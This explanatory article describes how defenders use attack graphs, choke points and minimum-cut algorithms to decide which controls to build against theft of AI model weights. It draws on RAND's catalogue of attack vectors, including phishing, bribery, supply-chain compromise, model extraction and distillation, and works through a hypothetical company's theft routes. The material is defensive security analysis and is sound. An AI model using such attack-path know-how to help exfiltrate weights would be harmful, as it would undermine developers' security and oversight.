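# Choke-point and minimum-cut analysis for protecting AI model weights

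## Model weights, the ways they can be stolen, and attack graphs

Choke-point and minimum-cut analysis is a method for deciding which security controls to build first. An analyst draws the known routes to something valuable as a network of steps, then looks for the smallest or cheapest set of steps whose removal closes every route. Security researchers developed the approach for ordinary computer networks. When applied to artificial intelligence, it aims to protect a model's weights from thieves who may be anyone from a lone amateur to a foreign intelligence service.

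### What a thief gets

A trained AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. The weights encode the model's abilities, so anyone who copies them can run the model on other hardware, without the developer's filters, usage limits or monitoring.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explains that a stolen copy of a model's weights is valuable because running it costs far less than producing it. Producing the weights takes data, algorithmic know-how and a great deal of computing, estimated at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy takes only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which a thief might infer from the weights themselves, and computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a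 token is about three quarters of a word). Those figures date from 2024, but the gap is so wide that later price changes hardly affect the argument.

Theft is also permanent, because a developer cannot recall a copied file. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Unauthorised use of a model through its normal interface is a lesser problem, because the developer can cancel the access key. This happened at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's document of that name. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained a key that let them use several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which was accessible for roughly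 two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had accessed the weights.

The defender's main natural advantage is the size of the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours to move over a connection carrying one gigabit per second. RAND argues that this size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, but the architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise. Most staff and all customers need only the model's answers, so a developer can put the weights behind interfaces that return answers and resist copying. A commercial developer cannot easily keep the weights offline, however, because customers query the model at all hours.

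### RAND's catalogue

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They combined the experts' suggestions with published evidence to list 38 attack vectors, meaning kinds of step an attacker can take towards the weights. They included a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully, if several experts vouched for it from non-public knowledge, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

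| Category | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that lacks the latest patches; exploiting a zero-day, a flaw the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff into giving up passwords; expanding the rights of a hijacked account |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | Flaws in login code; hidden backdoors; access to secrets on which a protocol depends |
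| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Wrong settings; extra, less protected copies of the data |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; model extraction; distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching machines with no outside connection; reading leaked electromagnetic signals |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planted devices; armed break-in; military takeover |
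| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromised equipment, code or vendors |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes; extortion; placing an agent in a job |

The ways to steal model weights range from using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device to sending an army. RAND concludes that strong security against one category of attack does not protect an organisation from the others.

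Two of the AI-specific entries, model extraction and distillation, do not require access to the original weights file, so controls around that file do little against them. In model extraction, an attacker reconstructs weights from a model's responses, and in distillation, the attacker trains a second model to imitate the first. The table also has no row for sending the file out over the network, although most digital thefts have to end that way.

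### How the scores work

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity: amateurs (OC1); professionals looking for easy opportunities (OC2); cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3); the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly states (OC4); and the top-priority operations of the most capable of these institutions (OC5). Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. RAND then scores how feasible each vector is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for 190 scores in all.

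The score is the rough likelihood that a single operation by an attacker of that class would succeed with that vector against an average technology company with only commonplace security. To succeed, the attacker must find that the weakness exists in the target, be able to exploit it, and be willing to go ahead given the cost and risk. Success means progress towards the weights, even if further steps remain, so taking over a random office device with no useful permissions does not count.

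The score applies to a single operation, so a developer with many enemies can face a high overall risk from a vector with a low score. If a vector works one time in ten and twenty independent groups each try it once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The scores are also rough. RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than calculated averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical intrusion, supply chains and human spies. They also agreed more about the three weaker classes of attacker than about the two stronger ones, so the scores are least certain for the attackers that are hardest to stop.

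RAND used the scores to build five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined as the protection needed against the attacker class of the same number. A measure that counters a particular vector is first required at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so measures aimed specifically at them are first required at SL4 or SL5.

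### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, and described their systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones (summarised in EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) traces the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the National Security Council and has examined the two companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

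Anthropic disputed how the story characterised the assessments, replying that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the precision of the rating, though the error could go either way, because an outsider cannot see every control a company runs or every documented control that fails in practice. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis in a newsletter about AI security, also puts frontier companies in general at roughly SL3, so the broad finding does not depend on the leak.

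According to the blog commentary, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) says that the protections for the company's most capable models are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together new zero-days. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers too. RAND's third attacker class includes insiders such as disgruntled employees, so a standard that leaves out sophisticated insiders fits "just below SL3" at least as well as "at SL3".

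Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to get harder, for three reasons. New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity. Models are improving faster than defences. And as developers close off legitimate ways to obtain a model's abilities, for instance by checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive.

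The appendix on weight security lists ten controls, including caps on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud identities, and network segmentation. The public version redacts caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. An outside reader can learn what kinds of control exist, but not how they work together or which routes they leave open.

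For stronger security, Rosen recommends isolating systems from external networks, tightening supply-chain controls and restricting what employees can reach, as summarised in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Each of these measures could slow model development, and a company that cannot adopt them all at once has to decide which to adopt first.

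### From a list to a graph

RAND's scores are a poor guide to that order. Suppose a security team rates phishing (tricking staff with fake messages) at 5 and a break-in to the server holding the weights at 3, so it spends its money on stopping phishing. Even if that defence works perfectly, an attacker can still reach the same staff network by bribing an employee or tampering with a supplier's software. In this example, all three attacks must pass through the weight server, which has the lower score.

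A flat list does not show which steps follow others, which can replace one another, or which are common to many thefts. RAND acknowledges that scoring attack vectors in isolation does not capture attackers' ability to combine them creatively. Its researchers compensated with judgement, revising the security levels through repeated consultation with experts about how measures interact and where one should back up another.

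A defender cannot repair the list by multiplying the scores along a route either, because a score on a five-point scale is not a probability. RAND's definition also already accounts for whether the attacker can carry out the earlier attacks that a vector requires, so multiplying would count those attacks twice.

The nodes of an attack graph are positions an attacker can hold, such as control of an employee's account. Its links are steps from one position to another. They have a direction, since a step from an ordinary account to an administrator's does not imply a step back. One node is the starting point and another is the target, here a copy of the weights outside the developer's control. An attack path is a chain of links, followed in their direction, from the starting point to the target. Cynthia Phillips and Laura Painton Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories introduced graphs of this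 kind in 1998, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, to find the paths most likely to succeed or requiring the least effort from the attacker.

A simple theft might have four steps:

1. From the internet to an employee's account, with a phished password.
2. From that account to an administrator's account, through an unpatched flaw.
3. From the administrator's account to the weight server, by logging in.
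4. From the weight server to the attacker's own machine, by copying the file across the network.

This path has five nodes and four links. Each link is a particular step in a particular company's systems, whereas RAND's vectors are kinds of step, so one vector can label dozens of links in a real graph. An attacker who has completed only the first link is still far from stealing the weights. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that the work was part of a bug-hunting programme. To judge how much such a break-in endangers weights, an analyst has to know which links lead onward from the position the attacker has gained.

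An attacker might instead have three ways to gain the employee's account (phishing, a bribe, or a supplier's tampered software), two ways to get from there to administrator rights, two ways to log in to the weight server, and one way out. The graph would then have 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8 links but 3 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 12 attack paths. A fourth way in would add one link and four paths. Analysts draw the links and let a computer work out the paths because the number of links grows by addition, while the number of paths grows by multiplication.

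The same graph shows what each control achieves. Blocking phishing leaves eight of the twelve paths open, and blocking one of the two ways to administrator rights leaves six. Blocking the single link out of the weight server closes all twelve, which makes that link a cut set. This result holds only for the graph as drawn. A forgotten backup in another data centre would give the attacker a second way out, and RAND assumes that some attack vectors remain unknown to security experts.

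## What choke points, cut sets and minimum cuts are

Few real systems have a single step that every attack route passes through. A defender usually has to block several steps, and can choose among many sets of steps that differ widely in cost. Graph theory has separate terms for a step that many routes share, a step that every route shares, and a set of steps that includes at least one from every route. Security writers often blur these terms, and a defender who confuses them can spend heavily and still leave a route open.

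### An example graph

Take an imaginary AI company. An attacker starts outside it and can gain a foothold by taking over an employee's laptop, compromising a supplier or recruiting an insider. Deeper in the company are four systems:

- the identity system, which decides who holds administrator rights
- the research cluster, where staff run experiments on the model
- the build pipeline, which assembles the company's software and installs it on its servers
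- the weight store, which holds the weights

A thief can take the weights out of the store over the network or on physical media, such as a USB drive. The cost of each link is what the defender would have to spend to block it completely, in any convenient unit, such as weeks of engineers' time.

| Link | Cost to block | Attack paths that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside → laptop | 12 | 2 |
| Outside → supplier | 15 | 2 |
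| Outside → insider | 20 | 4 |
| Laptop → identity system | 6 | 2 |
| Insider → identity system | 4 | 2 |
| Insider → research cluster | 4 | 2 |
| Supplier → build pipeline | 5 | 2 |
| Identity system → research cluster | 7 | 4 |
| Build pipeline → weight store | 8 | 2 |
| Research cluster → weight store | 9 | 6 |
| Weight store → attacker, by network | 10 | 4 |
| Weight store → attacker, by physical media | 3 | 4 |

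An attacker can reach the weight store by four routes:

1. Laptop, identity system, research cluster.
2. Insider, identity system, research cluster.
3. Insider, research cluster.
4. Supplier, build pipeline.

Each route can end over the network or on physical media, so the graph has 4 × 2 = 8 attack paths.

### Choke points and dominators

A choke point is a node or link that many attack paths share. The research cluster lies on six of the eight paths, so software that ranks systems by how many paths run through them would put it near the top. Blocking it leaves two paths open, and a thief needs only one. Both run through the supplier and the build pipeline, with one ending over the network and the other on physical media.

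*Safe Sequences via Dominators in DAGs for Path-Covering Problems* (2024) defines one node as a dominator of another if every path from the start to the second node contains the first. Equivalently, removing the first node cuts the second off from the start. Leaving aside the start and the target, only the weight store dominates the target in the example. The defender cannot remove the weight store without giving up the model, so finding this dominator is little help. No link lies on all eight paths, so blocking any one link still leaves a path to the target.

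Whether a node is a dominator depends on where the paths start and end. The supplier dominates the build pipeline because every path into the pipeline goes through it, but it lies on only two of the eight paths to the target. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) analyses an attack graph for the MiR100, a mobile industrial robot. The graph has 16 nodes, 24 links, four entry points and four targets. One node lies on every path from one of the entry points to three of the targets, so it is a dominator for those three pairs only. Most of the workable routes pass through at least one of four nodes, including this one. The four are choke points but not a cut set, because some routes avoid them all.

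Vendors of security software use "choke point" more loosely. Microsoft's training page *Identify attack paths and choke points* defines one as a node where multiple attack paths converge, and states only that fixing it can break several of them. SpecterOps, whose BloodHound tool draws attack graphs of company directories, applies the term to links instead. Its example is any link into "Tier Zero", the most critical accounts and systems. It describes such a link as one the adversary "must abuse" and as the best place to block the largest number of paths. Both descriptions can be true if only one link leads into Tier Zero. If forty do, the attacker has to use one of them but can choose which, and only the forty together form a cut set.

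Large path counts also sound more impressive than they are. SpecterOps' *See Your Enterprise Like an Attacker* advertises that cutting one choke point severs more than 17,000 attack paths on average. The number of paths multiplies with each stage, so a network with nine stages and three alternative links at each has 19,683 paths but only 27 links. Whether a thief gets through depends on how many paths remain open, which the advertisement doesn't report.

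### Minimal and minimum cuts

A cut set is a set of links whose removal blocks every path. In the example, the two links out of the weight store form a cut set, and so do the three links leading in from outside. A cut set is minimal if restoring any one of its links would reopen at least one path. The two links out of the weight store, together with the link from the research cluster to the weight store, form a cut set that is not minimal, because the two outbound links are enough by themselves.

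The example has 22 minimal cuts. One is the pair of exits. The other 21 each combine one of the three links on the supplier route with one of seven ways to close the remaining routes to the weight store. Their costs vary widely:

- 13 for the two exits (10 + 3)
- 14 for supplier → build pipeline and research cluster → weight store (5 + 9)
- 17 for the two links into the weight store (8 + 9)
- 47 for the three entrances (12 + 15 + 20)

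The minimum cut is the cut set with the lowest cost, here the two exits at 13. Guarding the entrances costs more than any other minimal cut in the graph, though it may be the more natural instinct. "Minimal" and "minimum" are easy to mix up, and older papers add to the confusion by using "cut" for what is now called a minimal cut and "disconnecting set" for any cut set.

Counting paths does not identify the minimum cut. The busiest link, which runs from the research cluster to the weight store, is not in the minimum cut, and a defender who blocks it first must spend at least 14 in total to close every path. With a budget of 12, the defender could block that link for 9 and physical media for 3, closing seven of the eight paths. An attacker could still take the weights through the supplier and out over the network. A budget of 13, spent differently, would close all eight paths.

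The number of controls is also an unreliable guide to a cut set's cost. Four cut sets in the example have two links each, and they cost 13, 14, 17 and 24. Counting controls works when they all cost the same, as they do in Cut-The-Rope, a mathematical game between an attacker moving along a path and a defender guarding nodes. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) proves that the defender's best strategy in this game is to guard a cut set with as few nodes as possible. Guarding nodes that do not form a cut set leaves a path unguarded, and guarding more nodes than necessary wastes effort.

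### Link cuts and node cuts

A cut set can consist of links, nodes or both. Removing a node removes every link that touches it, so isolating the research cluster would block three links. But the defender can stop attackers from passing through the cluster by blocking only its one outgoing link, at a cost of 9, or its two incoming links, at a cost of 11.

If isolating a whole system has its own cost, analysts can turn its node into a link so that a program that finds link cuts will also find node cuts. They split the node into an "in" half and an "out" half, attach all incoming links to the "in" half and all outgoing links to the "out" half, and join the halves with a new link whose cost equals the cost of isolating the system.

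The meaning of a node cut depends on what the graph's nodes and links represent. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) surveyed 70 kinds of attack graph and found several conventions. In some graphs, the nodes are conditions an attacker has achieved and the links are exploits, or ways to take advantage of a flaw. In others, the nodes are the exploits, so patching a flaw removes a node instead of a link. A third convention makes each node a machine, and one link may then stand for a whole chain of exploits between two machines. Comparing cut sizes across graphs is therefore risky, because a cut of two links could mean two patches in one company's graph and dozens of repairs in another's. The example follows the first convention.

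### The max-flow min-cut theorem

A computer could test every possible set of links in a graph with only 12 links, since there are 2¹² = 4,096 of them. A graph with 100 links has more than 10³⁰ sets, which is too many to test. A theorem about flows makes this search unnecessary.

Imagine that each link is a pipe whose capacity in litres per second equals the cost of blocking that link. Water enters at the attacker's starting point and leaves at the target, and at every node in between, as much flows out as flows in. The water is only a device for adding up costs and does not represent data or attackers. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the largest possible flow from start to target equals the cost of the minimum cut.

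Half of the theorem is easy to prove. Every path crosses every cut set, so all the water must pass through the pipes in any given cut set. The flow therefore cannot exceed those pipes' total capacity, which is the cut set's cost. This means the size of any flow is a lower bound on the cost of every cut set.

To find the largest flow, look for a path with spare capacity, send as much water along it as its tightest pipe allows, and repeat. In the example this takes four steps:

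1. Send 5 through the supplier, the build pipeline and the network exit. The link from supplier to build pipeline is now full.
2. Send 5 through the laptop, the identity system, the research cluster and the network exit. The network exit is now full, with 10.
3. Send 1 along the same route but out by physical media. The link from laptop to identity system is now full, with 6.
4. Send 2 from the insider straight to the research cluster and out by physical media. That exit is now full, with 3.

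The total flow is 5 + 5 + 1 + 2 = 13 litres, and no pipe carries more than its capacity. Every cut set must therefore have a total capacity of at least 13. The two exits have a total capacity of exactly 13, so they are a minimum cut. The same 13 litres enter through the three entrances, which could carry 47, so blocking the entrances means blocking 34 litres of capacity that no flow can use.

Anyone can check the answer by hand, without trusting the software that found it. The flow proves that no cut set totals less than 13, and the exits form a cut set that totals 13.

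The harder half of the theorem is that the maximum flow equals the capacity of the minimum cut in any network. Two RAND mathematicians, Ford and Fulkerson, published the proof in a 1956 journal paper, *Maximal Flow Through a Network*, after circulating it in a 1954 RAND memorandum, *Notes on Linear Programming*. The equality follows from how the search for spare capacity ends. In some graphs the search has to redirect water sent earlier, but it eventually finds no way to send more. All pipes leading out of the region that extra water can still reach must then be full, so they form a cut set whose total capacity equals the flow. In the example, this region contains everything except the target, and the full pipes leading out of it are the two exits.

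*On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (Schrijver, 2012) traces the minimum-cut problem to a secret report that T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross wrote for the US Air Force in 1955. Harris and Ross wanted to know how to sever the Soviet rail system, although Ford and Fulkerson presented the problem as one of moving as much freight as possible. Harris and Ross modelled the railways as a network of 44 nodes and 105 links. They found a flow of 163,000 tons into Eastern Europe and a cut with exactly the same capacity, which they labelled "The bottleneck". The Pentagon declassified the report in 1999 at Schrijver's request.

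### How fast computers can find the cut

Finding a maximum flow is fast even on large graphs. By the end of the 1990s, the best method took time roughly proportional to m^1.5, where m is the number of links (Schätzle, Meierhans and colleagues, 2026, *A Practical Combinatorial Interior Point Method for Minimum-Cost Flow*). For a million links, that is about a billion steps, a modest job for one computer. Real attack graphs can be this large. Active Directory is the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions in most large companies, and Ngo's doctoral thesis, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), reports that its real graphs have hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of links.

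In 2022 a team found an algorithm whose running time grows slightly faster than the number of links. *Almost-Optimal Approximation Algorithms for Global Minimum Cut in Directed Graphs* (2025) notes that a later version finds exact minimum cuts at this speed for both links and nodes. Everyday software still uses older methods because the new algorithm needs very complex data structures. Schätzle and colleagues built the first practical implementation and tested it on twelve families of networks. It scaled competitively with the standard programs on five families and better on two. On one of those two, a network ten times larger would take about 11 times as long, compared with about 30 times for the standard programs.

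A defender may also want to know the price of the runner-up, the cheapest cut that costs more than the minimum. In the example the runner-up costs 14, so a small error in the prices could change which cut is cheapest. *Directed Global Minimum Cut in Almost-Linear Time* (Fleischmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the first comparably fast way to find the runner-up's price. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra discovered the paper's main result.

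The theorem also covers several starting points and several targets. Analysts add one artificial node before all the starting points and another after all the targets, joined to them by links with capacities too high for a minimum cut to include. This works if any thief reaching any target counts as a loss. If each thief must be kept only from a particular target, the theorem can fail. Ford and Fulkerson gave a small network where the minimum cut has capacity 4 but the largest flow is 3. The fast methods also assume that each control blocks one link, and the problem is much harder when one control blocks several.

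### The attacker's cheapest path

The costs in the example are the defender's and don't measure how hard each step is for a thief. Blocking physical media might cost the company 3 because it only has to disable some ports, while a thief might have to place someone in the building to use that exit.

An attacker normally needs only one path, not a cut, and will prefer the path that takes the least money, time and risk of arrest. To find it, an analyst adds up the money, time and risk for the attacker along each path and picks the path with the smallest total. To find the minimum cut, the analyst adds up the defender's costs across each cut set and picks the set with the smallest total.

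Suppose the easiest theft goes through the supplier and takes an attacker 30 days of work, while the easiest theft by any other route takes 35. If the defender spends 5 units of budget to block the link from the supplier to the build pipeline, the attacker has to take another route, which adds five days of work. Blocking the two exits takes 13 units and leaves no path in the graph.

The cheaper measure can still be sensible for a company that cannot afford 13, since an attacker who values 35 days of work above the weights will give up. Researchers who study how to harden Microsoft directories pursue several such goals. Ngo describes disconnecting low-privilege accounts from the most powerful ones as a problem resembling minimum cut. Other researchers try to lengthen the shortest path to privileged systems, or to reduce the number of accounts and machines from which an attacker could reach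 those systems. Readers need to know which of these goals a program was pursuing to interpret its recommendation.

Attackers sometimes compute minimum cuts themselves. Grid operators estimate the state of a power network from its meters and use inconsistencies between readings to catch false data. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (Bi and Zhang, 2016) explains that an attacker who wants to falsify the estimate for one point undetected has to compromise every meter along a cut separating that point from a reference point. If each link is weighted by the effort needed to compromise its meter, the minimum cut is the attack that takes the least total effort.

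### The argument for building the cut first

The case for using the minimum cut to set priorities rests on five premises:

1. Every real theft follows a path in the graph.
2. The cut meets every path in the graph.
3. Each control in the cut works.
4. The costs are right.
5. The attacker cannot restore a blocked step.

If all five hold, the controls in the minimum cut stop every theft, and no cheaper set of controls could do so. The company should therefore build those controls before any others. It gets no guarantee until it has built all of them, because every control in a minimum cut is needed and at least one path stays open if any is missing.

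Only the claim that the cut meets every path can be checked mathematically. A program deletes the cut links and searches for any remaining route, which takes less work than finding the cut. The other premises can't be checked this way because they are claims about a particular company and its enemies.

The boldest assumption is that every real theft follows a path in the graph. A single link missing from the graph can move the minimum cut somewhere else or make the chosen one useless. Microsoft tells customers that an empty list of attack paths is "a positive security signal", but its software looks for paths that begin outside the organisation, such as at internet-exposed machines, so the four insider paths in the example would probably not appear. Harris and Ross saw the same danger in 1955. They criticised specialists who treated a railway as a collection of through lines, because traffic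 could take other routes even after bombers had closed all of those lines.

A minimal cut is fragile because each of its controls is the only barrier on at least one path, so all of them must work. Suppose that each of the two exit controls has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the other, and that the attacker can try both. The chance that at least one fails, which is enough to let the attacker through, is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. This chance rises with the number of controls in the minimal cut. Microsoft's software separates fixes that break a path entirely from fixes that only reduce the risk of exploitation, and only the first kind meets the requirement that every control works.

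If the cost estimates are wrong, the chosen cut still stops a thief, but the company may pay too much or choose a cut it cannot build. If blocking physical media really costs 5 instead of 3, the exits cost 15, and the cheapest cut becomes the pair of links costing 14. That pair also becomes the cheapest cut if the company cannot operate with the network exit closed, which an analyst would represent by giving that link an infinite cost. Ngo reports that this is a common obstacle in real directories, where some permissions are essential to daily work and the required cut may exceed the budget. Good estimates are hard to get in any field. Harris and Ross called estimating the capacity of a single railway line "largely an art", and dismissed one exact method partly because nobody could obtain data accurate enough to justify it.

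The last premise fails if the controls depend on something the attacker can capture. If the identity system in the example also governs who may administer the weight store, a thief who takes it over could re-enable the disabled ports or remove the limit on the network exit. The company's own staff can also reopen steps. When an administrator signs in to an ordinary Windows computer, it may keep their credentials in memory, where an attacker who controls the computer can steal them and gain the administrator's powers. Ngo points out that most research optimises defences for a single snapshot of the graph, while sign-ins and new permissions keep changing it. A cut that once closed every path may later leave one open, even if nobody has attacked it.

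## Cuts when one control blocks many steps or an attack needs several conditions

The max-flow min-cut theorem gives the cheapest cut when the defender pays to block each link separately and the attacker needs only one link to move from one position to the next. Many controls and attacks don't meet these conditions. A company that issues hardware login keys (small devices that staff must have with them to log in) pays for them once and blocks every step that relies on a stolen password. A thief copying weights from a server may need an administrator's login and an open route out at the same time, which is awkward to draw as a single chain of links.

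### One price for several links

Suppose three links in the imaginary company rely on stolen passwords: laptop → identity system, research cluster → weight store, and build pipeline → weight store. Blocking them one by one costs 6, 9 and 8, for a total of 23. Hardware keys for the whole staff cost 11 and block all three. Every route into the weight store ends with one of the last two links, so the keys close all eight attack paths. This is cheaper than blocking the two exits, which cost 13 and was the minimum cut when each link was priced separately.

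An ordinary minimum-cut program misses this cheaper option because it adds up prices link by link. It would count the price of the keys once for each link into the store, get a total of 22, and recommend the exits instead.

In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (2002), Jha, Sheyner and Wing labelled each link with the attack it uses, so that blocking an attack removes every link with its label. The defender's task, called the labelled-cut problem, is to find the fewest labels whose removal leaves no path from start to target. Zhang and Tang point out in *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps* (2019) that an ordinary minimum cut with equal link weights is the special case in which every link has its own label.

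Jha and colleagues' example has an attacker outside a network of two machines, one of which runs a database. The attacker has four types of attack:

- taking over a machine through a flaw in its remote-login service
- planting a file, through the file-transfer service, that makes a machine trust logins from other machines
- logging in by means of that trust
- gaining administrator rights through a flaw in a program on the machine itself

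A program that explored every attack sequence found that the attacker can control the database machine without the remote-login flaw but needs all three of the other types. Blocking any one of those three everywhere is therefore a labelled cut of size one, however many routes there are.

### Hitting sets

Each attack path can be written as a list of the attacks it uses. Blocking a set of attacks protects the target exactly when the set includes at least one attack from every list. Finding the smallest such set is called the hitting-set problem.

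Jha and colleagues proved that finding the smallest labelled cut is NP-complete. Checking a proposed cut is quick and works as it does for an ordinary cut, by deleting the blocked links and looking for a remaining route. But nobody knows a method that finds the smallest cut quickly in every case, and such a method would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. To show that the problem is hard, they turned any collection of lists into a graph with a separate path from start to target for each list, using the list's entries as labels. The smallest labelled cut of this graph is the smallest hitting set for the lists, so a fast method for labelled cuts would solve every hitting-set problem fast.

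Converting a graph to its lists is worse, because the number of paths grows much faster than the number of links. A chain of 20 stages with two alternative attacks at each has 40 links but 2²⁰ lists, about a million.

### What the greedy method guarantees

The greedy method blocks the attack that appears on the most lists, crosses off those lists, and repeats until none remain. It can use more controls than necessary. Suppose there are six possible thefts, each with one attack that no other theft uses. Stolen passwords also play a part in thefts 1, 2 and 3, unpatched software in thefts 4, 5 and 6, and USB drives in thefts 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy method blocks USB drives first, because they appear in four thefts. Thefts 3 and 6 remain and share no attack, so it needs two more controls, for a total of three. Blocking stolen passwords and unpatched software would have stopped all six thefts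 with two controls.

If no attack appears on more than *d* lists, the greedy method blocks at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d* times as many attacks as necessary. In the example, *d* is 4 and this factor is about 2.08, so the method could have chosen at most four controls.

This sum grows slowly, but in the chain of 20 stages each attack appears on 524,288 lists, and the guarantee weakens to a factor of nearly 14. The method still finds the minimum there, which is two blocked attacks. After it blocks one attack, every remaining path uses the alternative at the same stage, so it blocks that next and finishes.

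Counting the lists can itself be slow. Jha and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the graph has no loops and that no attack occurs twice on one path. They justify the assumption by labeling the same attack differently on different machines, but this separates steps that hardware keys would block together. They restore the grouping in a second stage, where each security measure covers a set of attacks and the defender looks for the fewest measures that cover the attacks chosen earlier. This is another hitting-set problem, and Sheyner and Wing's software, described in *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs*, chooses the measures with textbook approximations. Using two stages can miss the smallest set of measures, because the shortest list of attacks may need more measures than a longer one.

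### How close a fast method can get

Later research looked for better guarantees but mostly found limits. According to Zhang and Tang, the best known guarantee in terms of the number of links dates from 2012. Ignoring a constant factor, it ensures that a fast method chooses at most the square root of *m*/*k* times as many labels as the best answer, where *m* is the number of links and *k* is the number of labels in the best answer. For a graph with 10,000 links and a best answer of four labels, the factor is 50, so the method could choose up to 200 labels.

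A much better fast method may exist, but unless all NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, no fast method can guarantee an approximation factor below a certain bound. This bound grows faster than any power of the logarithm of the problem's size, but more slowly than any power of the size itself. The best known guarantee is far above this bound, and the results Zhang and Tang report don't settle how much a better method could narrow the gap.

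Zhang and Tang's own contribution concerns linear programming, a standard way to approximate hard problems. The method first solves an easier version of the problem that allows buying fractions of a control, then rounds the fractions to whole purchases. On a path of 100 links that all have the same label, the simplest version buys one hundredth of the control and counts that hundredth at every link, which adds up to a complete block. Buying the whole control costs 100 times as much. A stricter version counts each label only once per path, but Zhang and Tang proved that even this version can underestimate the cost by a factor that grows almost as fast as the cube root of the number of links.

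These are worst cases, and a company protecting weights may have few enough controls to avoid them. RAND's catalogue has 38 attack vectors. If each were one label, a program could test all 584,934 sets of five or fewer. On a graph with a million links, this would take roughly 600 billion steps, or minutes to hours on one computer. The work rises steeply with the number of labels in the answer, and a result that Zhang and Tang cite suggests that no method can avoid this. The theoretical limits matter most to a company choosing among thousands of separate patches and permissions. Ngo's hardening problems for Microsoft directories are an example, and they are also intractable.

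### Steps that need several conditions

Security analysts have long drawn attacks with two kinds of branching. The attacker needs only one of the options at an OR, but all of them at an AND. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) surveys more than 30 such methods and traces the idea to 1991, when Weiss adapted the fault trees that engineers use to study accidents. Most calculations on a tree take time proportional to its size, but the time may in theory grow exponentially if branches share a condition.

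An attack graph can avoid ANDs if each node records everything the attacker has gained so far. A step that needs two conditions then starts only from nodes where the attacker has both. Wachter calls this a state-enumeration graph. These graphs grow quickly. When Jha and colleagues added two machines, four attack types, and some new flaws and firewall settings to their small example, its graph reached 5,948 nodes and 68,364 links.

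The alternative is a dependency graph, which stays much smaller because it has one node for each condition and one for each exploit, however many combinations of them are possible. But the defender has to read it differently. Removing any one of the conditions an exploit requires will stop that exploit, but keeping the attacker from gaining a condition requires stopping every exploit that produces it.

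Attackers sometimes lose access they have gained, but dependency graphs usually leave this out. In Jha and colleagues' model, for example, the attack on the remote-login service also shuts the service down, so the attacker cannot use it again. A graph that omits such losses includes some impossible attacks. A defender who relies on it may overspend, but the omission will not cause them to miss a route.

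### Hardening as a logical formula

In *Efficient Minimum-Cost Network Hardening via Exploit Dependency Graphs* (2003), Noel, Jajodia and colleagues used logic to find settings of a network's initial conditions, such as which services are running, that guarantee the safety of a chosen resource. Initial conditions matter because administrators can change them directly, unlike conditions that result from earlier attack steps, such as "the attacker controls this machine".

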